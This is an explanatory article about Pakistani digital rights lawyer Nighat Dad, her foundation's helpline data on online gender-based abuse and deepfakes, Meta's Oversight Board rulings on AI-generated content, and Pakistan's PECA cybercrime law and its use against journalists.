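# Nighat Dad on digital rights, platform accountability and the Global South in AI governance

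## Nighat Dad's work and what their helpline records about online abuse

Nighat Dad is a Pakistani lawyer who campaigns for digital rights, meaning the privacy, free expression and safety of people who use the internet. She founded and runs the Digital Rights Foundation (DRF), a non-profit in Lahore that gives legal aid, teaches online safety and comments on law and policy. Most accounts of her career date the founding to 2012, though DRF says it has worked since 2013. She sits on the Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review some of its decisions about what people may post. She also served on the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a 39-member group that the UN Secretary-General appointed in October 2023.

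Jawad (2026), in *DRF Annual Report 2025*, describes the foundation as working in South Asia and the "global majority", Dad's usual term for the people of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. The term overlaps with the more familiar "Global South". Much of the foundation's daily work, though, takes place on a telephone helpline in Pakistan.

DRF opened its helpline in December 2016, after participants in its internet safety workshops, especially girls and young women, kept asking for help with abuse that was already under way. Such abuse is usually called technology-facilitated gender-based violence, meaning abuse of a person because of their gender that someone commits, or makes worse, with digital technology. Blackmail with intimate pictures is a typical example. By the end of 2025 the helpline had taken 23,032 complaints. That total also includes other problems, such as those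 of men who have lost money to fraudsters and journalists who can't get back into their accounts.

### How a case runs, and where it stalls

*Digital Security Helpline Annual Report* (Sarwar, Sajjad and Basit, 2026) gives the fullest account of the service. All three work for DRF and Dad helped edit the text, so it is an insider account.

In one of the helpline's cases, a 41-year-old woman in Lahore left her partner and about a month later found a post with her picture and phone number and a caption calling her a call girl. Strangers started phoning her. The man threatened to ruin her reputation unless she married him. She was too frightened to talk to an outsider, so her brother contacted the helpline for her. It is common for someone other than the victim to make the complaint, as happened in 491 of the 3,012 new cases in 2025.

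Most people phone the helpline, and the analyst who answers starts by limiting the damage. Callers need to save evidence, which is hard when a threat arrived as a "view once" picture on WhatsApp. If someone has broken into an account, the analyst talks the caller through changing passwords, adding a second login step and scanning for malicious software. Staff also provide counselling, though less often than DRF's descriptions of the service would suggest. They logged it in 19 cases in 2025, compared with 2,526 for legal guidance. The helpline can ask platforms to remove posts that break their rules through a channel reserved for "trusted partners", with uneven results. DRF's lawyers can help people with a formal complaint and accompany them in person. They assisted 68 people in 2025 and made 30 visits to courts and investigators' offices.

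DRF refers callers to the police when they want someone to identify or punish the abuser, because it can do neither itself. Staff referred 79% of the year's "cyber harassment" cases to the National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency (NCCIA), which replaced the cybercrime wing of the Federal Investigation Agency (FIA) in 2025. After a referral, many callers do not go on to file a complaint. Of 39 people who answered a DRF survey, 15 pursued legal action and 18 did not.

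Distance explains some of that. The agency has an online portal, but Sarwar and colleagues write that it often gives no response, and that anyone who gets one must then visit an office to verify the complaint. The agency has offices in 15 cities. DRF reports that only 51% of harassment cases came from a city with an office, but this looks too low. In the report's own city-by-city count, at most 1,070 of all 3,012 complaints came from anywhere else, including those with no known location, so at least 59% of the harassment cases must have come from a city with an office. Distance is still a real obstacle, since 892 complaints came from cities without an office.

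For many women, the journey to the police is less of a problem than going without a man from the household, which can lead to shaming, the loss of a phone or worse. These women have often asked the helpline not to involve their families.

Complainants also face long waits. Another woman in the report had paid 30,000 rupees to a man who was threatening to post her pictures, and he then demanded 100,000. The agency told her to return in 15 days, and then to allow 15 more for a follow-up. She spent whole days in the office and met people there who had been coming for two years. Eventually a lawyer threatened the man directly, and he deleted the pictures but continued his threats. In another case, someone had been using a woman journalist's name and photographs for fake accounts since 2021. Her case stayed open for nearly a year before investigators closed it because, by her account, they could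 not trace IP addresses, the numbers that identify a device's internet connection. In the Lahore case the agency did register a complaint, but the ex-partner continued from new accounts for some time.

DRF chose these cases, which give the complainants' accounts but not the agency's. One is more favourable to the investigators, who summoned the accused man, seized his phone and froze his bank account. But national figures also suggest that enforcement is weak. According to UN Pakistan's *Pakistan’s National Strategy to Counter Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence*, people in Pakistan made 135,000 cybercrime complaints in 2024, and 826 cases went to prosecution, equal to about 0.6% of complaints. The complaints cover all kinds of cybercrime, some will not have described a crime, and some 2024 prosecutions may have begun with complaints from earlier years, but the rate would still be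 low after any plausible correction for these factors.

### Why a fake can still be dangerous after someone exposes it

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a person seems to do or say something they did not. In Index on Censorship's *The journalists being threatened with artificial intelligence* (2024), Dad argued that generative AI makes gender-based abuse "even more difficult to address", and called it photoshopping "in a more sophisticated manner". An abuser can now alter a picture or recording very quickly, and other people struggle to tell the result from an original.

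The same article describes the attacks on the television journalist Gharidah Farooqi, who according to Dad faces more of them than any other journalist. They began in 2014, when Farooqi was covering a protest march led by the politician Imran Khan and people posted doctored photos of her with sexist comments. Those photos were made without generative AI, but ten years later her attackers had that as well. Farooqi complained to the FIA eight times, and the agency acted only on the latest complaint, after someone had published her home address and phone number and she was getting rape and death threats. Her account doesn't suggest that the FIA had failed to act earlier because it couldn't tell fake images from real ones. Farieha Aziz, who co-founded the digital rights forum Bolo Bhi, told Index on Censorship that Pakistan's 2016 cybercrime law already covers doctored pictures, and blamed the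 FIA for giving these cases too little priority.

Politicians have been targeted in similar ways. An AFP report published in Dawn, *Deepfakes weaponised to target Pakistan’s women leaders* (2024), describes a video that put the face of Azma Bokhari, information minister of Punjab province, on the sexualised body of an Indian actor. Bokhari took the matter to the Lahore High Court, where she had to remind people "again and again" that the video was fake. A deepfake of the provincial lawmaker Meena Majeed showed only a hug with the chief minister of Balochistan, but a caption called it an insult to Baloch culture. Doctored videos of Punjab's chief minister, Maryam Nawaz Sharif, show her dancing with opposition leaders.

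AFP debunked the Majeed video, but debunking often doesn't remove the danger to the woman, because the danger comes from what other people will think of her family. Sadaf Khan of the non-profit Media Matters for Democracy told AFP that after such a video the whole family's honour is lost, which can put the woman in danger. *Board to Address Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation* (2026), Digital Rights Foundation's comment to the Oversight Board, describes a call to the helpline about an actor whose brother knew that the pictures of her were fake but said he would kill her if anyone else saw them. This is one case at second hand, but the threat in it depended entirely on other people seeing the pictures.

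If that is right, corrections, warning labels and hiding the post from minors do little for the woman. DRF therefore wants platforms to take such material down, and the Oversight Board ordered one such removal in its *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* decision. Publicly identifying a video as fake isn't enough to get it removed. *Undress, Redress, Oppress* (Sajjad, 2025), an essay in DRF's magazine, describes how the journalist Benazir Shah publicly identified a video that appeared to show her dancing in a London bar as a deepfake, but it stayed up on X.

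This is slightly at odds with Dad's point about realism. If a fake that everyone recognises can still get a woman killed, better detection won't protect her, and a crude fake may be harmful enough. A real photograph may be too, since Sarwar and colleagues describe abusers who circulate ordinary pictures with a suggestive caption, emoji or song. AI clearly increases the supply because, as Sajjad points out, an abuser used to need some skill with Photoshop and now needs only a smartphone. Dad's argument about realism seems to strike audiences as her strongest, but speed and cost matter more.

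### What the complaint figures can and cannot show

The helpline's totals for the last two full years are below. The 2024 figures come from Digital Rights Foundation's *Over 20,000 cases of Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence (TFGBV)* (2025), and the 2025 figures come from Sarwar and colleagues.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New complaints | 3,171 | 3,012 |
| Cyber harassment | 2,741 | 2,586 |
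| Cases involving women | 1,772 | 1,709 |
| Cases involving minors | 124 | 159 |
| Cases involving journalists and media workers | 121 | 94 |

DRF reports that women made up 58% of callers in 2025 (the count in the table gives 57%). The "cyber harassment" category is broader than its name suggests. The helpline recorded 672 complaints of financial fraud in 2025, but only 426 complaints of any kind fall outside the harassment category, so at least 246 of the fraud complaints must have been counted as harassment.

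The 2025 report lists 32 complaints of deepfakes or other AI-generated material, about 1% of all complaints, and 30 of them came from women or trans women. It also lists 361 complaints of image-based abuse, 150 of non-consensual intimate images and 293 of sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual material. The real share involving AI could be higher, because DRF's "image-based abuse" category includes edited pictures and victims may not know what software the abuser used.

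Sarwar and colleagues also report that AI cases fell from 2024, but they don't give the earlier number. They warn against concluding that the harm is shrinking, because DRF's researchers saw more AI imagery in online discussion of news events. European helplines, by contrast, are seeing AI in more and more cases, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Latest helpline trends quarter 4 2025*.

Dad's public statements go further than this. In Digital Rights Foundation's *Rise in Cases Involving Minors Flags Urgent Child Online Safety Crisis* (2026), Dad warns that "AI is scaling harm at speed" and cites two figures in support. The first, that nearly one in four women globally already experience AI-enabled abuse, appears to come from a UN Women study of women in public life, who attract far more abuse than most women. The second is a 28% rise in the helpline's cases involving minors, but those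 cases cover every sort of complaint, and DRF does not say how many involved AI. The rise may also be partly due to DRF's own outreach, which reached 2,857 pupils at 16 schools in Lahore. Dad makes a more defensible claim in Digital Rights Foundation's *Inside Pakistan’s Digital Abuse Crisis* (2026), which lists deepfakes with hacking and sextortion as "tools of control" against women and marginalised communities.

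The press made a larger mistake about the trend. Baloch (2026), in *Digital Threats Against At-Risk Communities in Pakistan*, analysed 5,041 helpline cases, 2,029 from 2024 and 3,012 from 2025. ProPakistani's *Pakistan’s Online Harassment Problem Is Getting Worse* (2026) presented this as an increase from one year to the next, which would be a jump of 48%. But Baloch's data begin in May 2024, so the 2,029 cases appear to cover eight months:

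- May to December 2024: 2,029 ÷ 8 ≈ 254 a month
- January to December 2025: 3,012 ÷ 12 = 251 a month

The helpline received 3,171 complaints in 2024, or 264 a month, and complaints fell 5% in 2025. The 2024 figure matches the rise in DRF's running total, from 16,849 complaints at the end of 2023 (Digital Rights Foundation, 2023) to 20,020 a year later.

Dawn likewise reported a "sharp rise" in cyber harassment cases, although they fell from 2,741 to 2,586 that year. Baloch and the Digital Rights Foundation contributed to this misreporting. Baloch gives the two annual figures side by side without noting that one covers only part of a year, and the Foundation described "a sustained surge" in its April 2026 release.

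Shorter helpline hours could account for the whole 5% drop in complaints, so the drop doesn't show that abuse fell. DRF described the helpline as open seven days a week in April 2025, but by March 2026 it was open five. Complaint numbers also depend on who has heard of the service and who can get to a phone. Three quarters of callers found the helpline through social media, and Sarwar and colleagues cite figures showing that 58% of women in Pakistan own a mobile phone, against 93% of men. Balochistan produced 3% of the Pakistani cases, which DRF attributes to poor access and low awareness. Baloch describes an "evidence paradox" in which the worst harassment leaves the least public trace because it drives people offline or into private channels.

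Baloch counts types of complaint, so one caller who reports hacking, blackmail and threats is counted in all three categories. ProPakistani reported 514 cases of image-based abuse and deepfakes for women and trans women, but that figure also counts complaint types. It covers 20 months and doesn't separate the deepfakes from the rest.

The complaints can establish that certain things happen and how institutions respond. A few dozen detailed cases can show that investigators send people away or that a verification rule forces them to travel. The records are weaker evidence of how well the helpline works. In DRF's survey, 37 of 39 respondents said its digital help had reduced their risk, but those 39 are about 1% of the year's callers, and grateful people are probably more likely to fill in a form. Measuring how common the abuse is would require surveying a random sample of the population, including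 people who have never heard of DRF. Sajjad quotes a 2018 DRF survey in which 72% of Pakistani women said they had experienced online harassment, but does not say how the foundation chose the women it asked.

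## How platforms moderate languages other than English, and what Meta's Oversight Board can change

Content moderation is how a platform decides, through software or people, whether to remove, label, limit or keep what users post. On Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns, software also selects which complaints a person will read, and many are never selected. The Oversight Board can overrule Meta on individual posts, but it can only advise on Meta's rules and how the company handles reports.

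### From a user's report to the Board

In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video, apparently made with AI, of a woman adjusting a tight dress so that her underwear showed in a few frames. According to the Oversight Board, Meta's software flagged the video the next day as possibly harmful and likely to spread, but did not rank it high enough for human review. A few days later two users reported it as pornography, but no reviewer saw those reports either. One of them appealed to Meta, again without a review. That user, who said the video impersonated a friend without her consent, then appealed to the Board.

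A committee of Board members chooses which appeals to hear. According to an early guide from the Oversight Board, the public then has two weeks to comment, and five members study the case and bring a decision to the full Board, which approves it by majority vote. Specialists at Meta looked at the Instagram video only when the Board asked about it. They concluded that it broke no rule, but they hid it from users under 18. The Board overruled them on 23 June 2026, about nine months after the video went up.

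The Board's ruling on a particular post binds Meta, which said it would comply with this one within seven days. Meta also acts on identical posts in the same context when it finds that technically and operationally possible. The Board can only recommend broader changes, such as a new rule or a better reporting form. Meta has to respond publicly within 60 days, but it can refuse.

### Where the system fails users in Pakistan

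Harassment in Pakistan often relies on coded language, local slang and religious or political insinuation. Baloch argues that reviewers and software are likely to dismiss these as harmless, and calls this a problem of context more than of language, because a moderator has to know what a remark implies about someone's faith or family. Missing those implications can be dangerous. Sarwar and colleagues write that online hate and false accusations against religious minorities often contribute to mob violence, and the helpline took eight complaints in 2025 about blasphemy accusations or threats to make them.

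The evidence for Baloch's claim is thin. Baloch interviewed five people, all previous users of the helpline, and drew on 76 feedback forms, mainly about the helpline's own service, but quotes no post that moderators got wrong. Neither of these DRF reports gives an error rate for Urdu, Roman Urdu (Urdu in Latin letters), Pashto or Punjabi. To get one, researchers would have to collect posts in each language, ask fluent speakers which of them broke the rules, and check what the platform had done. In *AI, Platform Profiteering Through Hate, and the Feminist Reckoning Pakistan Urgently Needs*, an essay on DRF's website, Hija Kamran complains that violent and misogynistic videos in Urdu reach large audiences on YouTube with little moderation, but gives no measurements either.

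DRF does have figures for the removal and account-recovery requests that it sends as a trusted partner. It made 221 in 2025, of which 133 went to Meta. Sarwar and colleagues report these results:

| Platform | Average response (days) | Median response (days) | Outcome, according to DRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 1.5 | 1.5 | All resolved |
| TikTok | 1.6 | 1 | Most resolved |
| X | 2 | 2 | No comment |
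| YouTube | 2.4 | 3 | Many rejected |
| Facebook | 5.4 | 3 | Inconsistent |
| Instagram | 6.1 | 3 | Inconsistent |

The averages for Facebook and Instagram are about twice the medians, so a few requests must have taken far longer than the rest. Some of DRF's took 28 to 90 days, or more. DRF has a special channel for its requests, so ordinary users probably wait longer. Baloch describes people who take screenshots, fill in forms and appeal, but eventually stop reporting because it isn't worth the effort.

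YouTube replied quickly but mostly refused to act. It sent standard replies that the content broke no rule, even after DRF had explained the context and pointed to local law. DRF believes the material did break YouTube's rules, but YouTube's side is missing. Still, these rejections suggest that understanding the language is only part of the problem. A moderator may know what a caption implies about a fully clothed woman and still find that no rule covers it. Experts who advised the Board similarly said that many platforms define sexual harm by Western standards and look mainly for nudity or sexual acts.

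Meta has announced that it will use more advanced AI for moderation, which it says can work in any language and keep up with regional code words, slang and the meanings of emoji. That could help a great deal with the failures Baloch describes, but it won't help where a rule is too narrow or where Meta offers a service in only a few places. For example, Meta has a special form for reporting intimate images, with an option for deepfakes, but at the time of the Board's ruling only residents of Texas and Florida could use it.

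### Dad's case against leaving safety to the owner

In December 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X), Dad wrote an article about the damage to its safety systems. Musk had cut safety staff and dissolved the Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside advisers. Dad argued that these changes, which commentators in the United States and Europe treated as a sudden collapse, had brought users there level with everyone else, who were already "abandoned and ignored by social media platforms". Users in the global majority, she wrote, had only ever received a small fraction of safety resources, and many could not simply move to another platform.

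DRF had seen posts that incited violence against feminists and journalists spread on the old Twitter, and had also seen clumsy automated systems censor too much. Dad argued mainly that Twitter had never built transparent systems that gave users power over the company, so a new owner could throw out whatever protection existed. She asked whether other platforms had safeguards that would survive a change of ownership.

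The article gives no figures for the "small fraction", so readers have to rely on DRF's six years of experience reporting content to Twitter. The argument about ownership doesn't depend on figures, since Musk had just demonstrated it.

Meta's changes of January 2025 extend the argument to a company without a new owner. Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users. Fact-checking continued elsewhere, including in the Philippines and Israel. Kamran, whose essay gives personal views and not Dad's, objects more to Meta's new rules on hateful conduct. These allow users to call transgender people "it" and gender-diverse people mentally ill, and permit some insults in a political or religious context. Kamran fears the effect in Pakistan, where religious bigotry is already common in politics.

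Meta presented the changes as a way to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes, and Dad's complaint about overbroad censorship shows that the mistakes were real. But a safeguard that the same management can withdraw at any time is even weaker than one that lasts until the company is sold. Meta may also be devoting fewer resources to enforcing its rules. The Oversight Board reported in its March 2026 decision, *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, that many trusted partners found Meta less responsive than before, partly because it had cut the capacity of its internal teams.

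### A fabricated video of Haifa

That decision concerned a video that appeared on Facebook on 15 June 2025, two days into a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran. It showed wrecked buildings and smoke, with text presenting it as live footage from Haifa, in northern Israel. A user in the Philippines posted it on a page that claimed to be a news source and had 161,000 followers. The news agency Agence France-Presse identified a very similar video on TikTok as an AI fake.

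The Facebook copy drew more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it a total of nine times, but Meta's software did not send it to a reviewer. Another program queued it for outside fact-checkers the day it went up, but they never reached it because Meta flags more material than they can check.

The text on the video was in English, so a shortage of reviewers who know other languages can't explain this failure. Country and language still partly determine whether Meta shows a flagged post to fewer people while the post waits for a fact-checker. Meta had no fact-checkers in Iran.

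The video didn't get a label either. Meta's software could add the ordinary "AI Info" label only to still images, so a video normally received one only if its uploader disclosed using AI. Meta also has a "High Risk AI" label for fakes that are especially likely to deceive the public about something important, but only its in-house policy teams can apply it. They first looked at the video after the Board had taken the case, and decided that too much time had passed for a label to matter. Meta also argued that it had no duty to remove the video because the video did not contribute directly to a risk of imminent physical harm.

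The Board agreed with Meta about removal, but ruled that the video should have carried the High Risk AI label. By then the video was gone, so Meta could not carry out this binding order. The Board's questions about who was behind the page had led Meta to investigate and disable three accounts for breaking its rules on fake identities, spam and related abuses, which also took down the page and the video. Until then, the page had been eligible to earn money through one of Meta's programmes.

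The Board also made seven recommendations. Its co-chair, Khaled Mansour, in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, describes how Meta answered them on 8 May 2026:

| What the Board recommended | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| A separate set of rules for AI-generated content | Declined |
| Crisis reviews that do not depend on warnings from outside partners | Existing practice already covers this |
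| Visible records of where a picture or video came from | Partly implemented |
| Better tools for detecting AI content | Partly implemented |
| Origin data and watermarks on everything Meta's own AI tools make | Partly implemented |
| Much more frequent use of the high-risk labels | Assessing feasibility |
| Published penalties for users who hide their use of AI | Assessing feasibility |

Mansour was unimpressed by the claim about existing practice. Meta prepares lists of harmful false claims before critical events, which helps only in crises it can predict.

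The recommendation on detection tools could matter most for Pakistan. The Board will count it as complete only when Meta publishes data on how well the tools perform by language and country. The data would not cover slang or insults, but it would show whether the tools detect AI content as well in Urdu as in English.

### Sexualised deepfakes of private people

The Instagram case depended on consent. Meta removes an intimate image as non-consensual if it appears private and non-commercial, the person in it is nude or nearly nude, and there is some sign that the person did not agree to its publication. The sign can be a vengeful caption, a report from the police, the press or a victims' representative, or a complaint from the person shown. The woman in the video had closed her account and not complained. Meta therefore said it had no indication that she was "a real person", though it accepted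 that it would have removed the video if she had reported it.

The Board rejected this reasoning. It held that AI-generated impersonation is non-consensual by default, and that an age limit was not enough.

Meta's reliance on outside signals had already caused problems in 2024, when the Board decided two cases about explicit AI images of female public figures. The Board upheld Meta's removal of an image of an American woman and overturned its decision to leave up one of an Indian woman. BOOM's *Oversight Board Urges Meta to Tweak AI Generated Explicit Content Policy* reported that the American woman's image was already in a bank that Meta uses to find and delete copies. Meta added the Indian woman's image only after the Board asked about it, and said it had not done so earlier because there had been no media reports. Meta was also automatically closing some appeals over such images after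 48 hours.

A rule that depends on press coverage favours women whom the press covers. The woman in the 2026 case was not a public figure and was never likely to be the subject of a news report, so the whole burden fell on her.

In 2024 the Board asked Meta to treat AI manipulation of a sexual image as a sign of missing consent. It also asked Meta to replace the phrase "derogatory sexualized photoshop" in its rules, because "non-consensual" would be clearer than "derogatory" and Photoshop is only one of many tools. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works on video and technology, says Meta ignored these recommendations. That is a little harsh, since Meta added AI-generated images to its rule on intimate imagery in October 2025. But it still doesn't treat AI manipulation as a sign of missing consent.

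In its 2026 decision, the Board repeated the consent-signal request in a narrower form, covering only sexualised impersonations of real people. It also recommended that users be able to name trusted friends or relatives who can report on their behalf, and that reporting forms everywhere include a category for AI impersonation. In its reply, last updated in September 2026, Meta marked all three recommendations as "assessing feasibility". For the consent signal, this is close to a refusal, because Meta also wrote that it did not believe it was operationally feasible.

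Meta objects that a presumption against consent would also remove AI images that people willingly share of themselves. The Board conceded that this would sometimes happen. Removing some of those images still seems better than leaving up nonconsensual ones, because someone who posted an AI picture of herself can say so on appeal, while a woman who has left the platform may not know that a video of her exists.

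On the proposal for trusted contacts, Meta says it can't verify at scale who is entitled to speak for a victim. That is a fair worry about strangers, but less so about contacts the user has chosen in advance. The proposal wouldn't help a woman without an account, because she couldn't choose any contacts. Some Board members wanted Meta to consider accepting reports from other users who recognise her.

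### How much the Board can change

Meta funds the Board indirectly. Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), a company set up by a trust administers the Board. The Board overruled Meta in both 2026 cases and on the Indian image, and its rulings would probably have been gentler if Meta's money bought leniency. These few cases can't rule out subtler effects of funding, but a more obvious weakness is that the Board has little power over policy. It had no binding say over the changes of January 2025.

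The complaint about speed is stronger. The Board's rules originally allowed 90 days from Meta's last decision on a post. In March 2021, according to Lawfare's *General Documents*, the starting point was moved to when the Board assigns a case to a panel, which leaves out the user's wait before then. The war lasted twelve days, and the Haifa ruling came 268 days after the video. Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) dates the selection of the case to 18 November, so more than half of the 268 days had passed before the Board took it up.

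The Board also can't hear most victims' cases. Its attention led to human review of each of the 2026 posts, but DRF alone sent Meta 133 requests in a year. The Board's wider value therefore depends on its recommendations, and Mansour writes that Meta has implemented 75% of them "in full or in part" since 2021. That is a respectable record, although the figure comes from a co-chair and "in full or in part" is a broad category. The record on AI is worse. The three decisions discussed here contain 14 recommendations, and the accounts that Meta and the Board published between May and September 2026 don't agree that any of them has been fully implemented. Some of the recommendations are recent, but others date from 2024.

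Dad sits on the Board, and Digital Rights Foundation (DRF) asks Meta to remove posts and sends comments to the Board. In its comment on the Instagram case, DRF urged platforms to presume that a private person has not consented when there are credible signs of impersonation or AI manipulation. The Board cited the comment several times and reached a similar conclusion. This doesn't show that Dad influenced the result, since outside experts the Board consulted also favoured such a presumption.

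The Board's charter, as quoted in Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019), bars "actual or perceived conflicts of interest" that could compromise a member's judgement. The bylaws include a code of conduct, and Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) promised rules for disqualifying members. DRF had no evident stake in the Instagram video, and anyone may comment on a case. But the Board doesn't name the members of its panels, so outsiders can't tell whether Dad sat on this panel or recused herself. Because the charter covers perceived conflicts, the Board would do well to disclose a member's role whenever that member's organisation has commented on a case.

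Closer scrutiny of DRF's comment would have helped in at least one place. DRF wrote that its helpline had handled cases of Pakistani women living in Italy or the UK who were killed for "honour", but it did not say that AI images had played a part in the killings. In its decision, the Board listed these cases among the helpline's cases of AI-generated image abuse.

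## Pakistan's cybercrime law, the 2024 election and the national AI policy

Pakistan's main law for prosecuting people over online posts is the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act (PECA), which the National Assembly passed on 11 August 2016. Dad campaigned against the bill, although she agreed that Pakistan needed a cybercrime law. Her helpline now refers callers to the agency that enforces the act.

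### What PECA made criminal

PECA covers hacking, fraud and other computer crime, but it also restricts speech. The table lists the offences that matter most here. The last comes from the Gazette of Pakistan's *Prevention of Electronic Crimes (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025), and the rest come from the Parliament of Pakistan's *Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act, 2016* (2016).

| Section | Offence | Longest prison term |
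|---|---|---|
| 9 | Glorifying terrorist crimes, people convicted of them, or banned groups | 7 years |
| 11 | Spreading material likely to advance religious, sectarian or racial hatred | 7 years |
| 20 | Publishing something known to be false that intimidates a person or harms their reputation or privacy | 3 years |
| 21 | Publishing sexual images of a person, or their face on such images, to harm, blackmail or take revenge | 5 years |
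| 24 | Cyberstalking, including sharing someone's picture without consent in a way that harms them | 3 years |
| 26A (added in 2025) | Spreading false information likely to cause fear, panic, disorder or unrest | 3 years |

The fake video of Azma Bokhari fits section 21 almost exactly. The section wouldn't cover the one of Meena Majeed, because a hug isn't sexually explicit, so a prosecutor would need section 20 or 24. Victims of any of the three offences could also ask the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA), the telecoms regulator, to remove or block the material. The NCCIA investigates these crimes.

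### Why Dad opposed a law that she thought Pakistan needed

While the bill was waiting for a vote in the Senate, Dad told Jamal, in *The Trouble With Pakistan's Cybercrimes Bills*, that there was "no doubt" about the need for effective legislation. She objected mainly to clause 34, now section 37 of the Act, which let the PTA block websites and posts that it considered immoral, obscene or contrary to the glory of Islam or the national interest. Dad thought the government had left these terms undefined to give itself room to act.

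The government replied that it had copied them from Article 19 of the constitution, as Dad recounted in The News on Sunday's *Look at what we were negotiating for and what we got* (2016). This is a weak defence, because a constitution can list the broad purposes for which parliament may restrict speech, but a law that only repeats the list leaves an official to decide what people may read. LEAP Pakistan's guide to the law defends the blocking power as a way to protect public order and safety, but a narrower power could do that too.

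The government also argued that "our daughters and sisters are being abused online" and needed a remedy. Dad, who dealt with such abuse in her work, agreed but suggested amending section 509 of the Penal Code, which already punished insults to a woman's modesty. The government had the stronger argument here, because a specific offence for sexual fakes, with a way to get them removed, helps victims in ways that a general ban on insults doesn't. But this argument supports sections 21 and 24, not the blocking of posts about the national interest.

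Dad sometimes overstated the danger. She told Jamal that anyone guilty of harming the prime minister's reputation could go to prison for "at least three years", but three years was the maximum, and the offence applied only if the person knew the information was false.

Parliament narrowed the bill in places. An earlier version of the National Assembly of Pakistan's *Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act, 2016* (2016) would have punished people for glorifying someone merely accused of terrorism. Dad and other campaigners also tried to remove a rule that made internet providers keep users' data for a year, then to cut the period to three months. Both attempts failed, but the campaigners secured a requirement that officials get a judge's warrant before looking at the data. Dad called the result a bad law made slightly better. According to an article for the Heinrich Böll Foundation (2018), a German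 political foundation, the bill's drafters had tried throughout to keep the process secret and avoid consultation.

### The 2025 amendments

Parliament moved faster in 2025. A committee reported on the National Assembly of Pakistan's *Prevention of Electronic Crimes (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) on 23 January, and the president signed it six days later.

The new section 26A is broader than the old section 20. Section 20 applies only if the accused knows the information is false and it harms a particular person. Section 26A applies if the accused has "reason to believe" the information is false and it is likely to cause panic or unrest, even if it harms nobody. A reporter who publishes a disputed death toll could face an investigation into whether they should have doubted it.

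The amendments also provide for a Social Media Protection and Regulatory Authority. The federal government appoints its chair and five of its eight other members, and the remaining three are officials. The government can give the regulator binding policy instructions and makes the final decision on what counts as policy. The regulator can order platforms to remove material that is "against the ideology of Pakistan", that it has good reason to think is fake, or that spreads damaging falsehoods about anyone, including judges and members of the armed forces.

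Some of the amendments could help the women who call Dad's helpline. The regulator must rule on a complaint about false information within 24 hours, which would be a great improvement for someone whose case has been open for nearly a year. People other than the victim can also make a criminal complaint, as relatives often need to do. But this means a stranger can file one against a journalist, and a minister accused of corruption can use the 24-hour procedure too. The regulator can also impose temporary blocks of up to 60 days, while the tribunal that hears appeals has 90 days to decide, so such a block could end before the tribunal ruled on it.

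DRF's response appears in Shmyla Khan's study (2025) in *Emerging Technologies in Pakistan*, which calls the grounds for removal vague and broad. When the study came out in December, the new regulator was not yet functioning, so the PTA was still blocking content, and nobody outside the PTA knew whether it used AI to do so. Shmyla Khan wants parliament to repeal every part of PECA that criminalises legitimate speech, and wants officials to give reasons whenever an automated system blocks something.

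### Whom the law has protected

Bokhari belongs to the party that passed PECA. In the AFP report that Dawn published, she said the law needed strengthening and its investigators needed better training. The training seems more urgent, given how few complaints lead to a prosecution. A journalist in one of DRF's focus groups described a case in Gilgit-Baltistan where police arrested the maker of an AI image of a woman politician, but many people who had seen the image never heard that it was fake. Another journalist in the same group said police were reluctant to act on such images unless the woman was important.

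Journalists have become frequent targets of the law. In June 2026, the NCCIA opened a case against journalist Razi Tahir for allegedly posting false information on X, according to Journalism Pakistan's *Journalist Razi Tahir gets bail in PECA case*. A court granted him eight days' bail but later cancelled it, and the outlet's *Journalist Razi Tahir arrested in PECA-linked case* reported his subsequent arrest. That November, its *Who protects journalists from misuse of PECA in Pakistan?* described PECA cases and raids against three journalists in Quetta.

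The NCCIA arrested another journalist, Shahid Maitla, in Islamabad on 18 November. Journalism Pakistan's *NCCIA arrests journalist Shahid Maitla in Islamabad* reported that the case came from Quetta and that the authorities had not disclosed the charges. Several international press freedom groups condemned the arrest, according to IANS's *Global press freedom groups accuse Pakistan of misusing cybercrime laws* (2026). Maitla has since got bail. Official notices are now enough of a risk that Journalism Pakistan's *What to do if you receive an NCCIA notice in Pakistan* advises recipients on finding a lawyer and protecting their devices.

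These reports support Dad's 2016 warning that a law which seems dormant is the most dangerous kind, because officials can use it against anyone at any time. They don't establish whether the posts in question were false or what share of PECA cases involve journalists.

*Why Pakistan's cybersecurity law will not help women journalists*, a commentary by an intern at the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, argues that when women speak publicly about abuse, abusers could now report them for spreading false information. It says this has already happened under section 20. Section 26A seems harder to use this way, since one woman's account of harassment is unlikely to cause public panic, but a complaint can frighten her even if it doesn't lead to a conviction.

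### AI in the 2024 election

On 17 December 2023 the party of Imran Khan, the jailed former prime minister, held an online rally because the authorities had restricted its public meetings. Near the end, viewers heard a speech in Khan's voice. According to The Nation's *In the "Year of Elections," Is AI on the Ballot?* (2024), the party's media team wrote the speech from notes that Khan's lawyers had smuggled out of prison, and an AI program trained on recordings of Khan generated the audio. A disclaimer told viewers that the voice was artificial.

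A few weeks later The Economist published an article under Khan's name. Khan said that AI had written it, but the party's media team then said that he had written it himself. In *The deepfake elections are here*, Dad (2024) used both episodes to argue that synthetic media "can indeed influence the mindset of voters" and eventually affect election results.

The speech is a poor example of the danger Dad feared, because Khan's party made it from what it said were his notes and labelled it as AI-generated. Usama Khilji, who directs the digital rights forum Bolo Bhi, told The Nation that it was an effective way around the persecution of the party. A fake that attributes damaging statements to an opponent is much closer to what Dad feared. Before Bangladesh's election in January 2024, one such video appeared to show an exiled opposition leader urging his party to keep quiet about Gaza, a potentially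 disastrous position in a mostly Muslim country.

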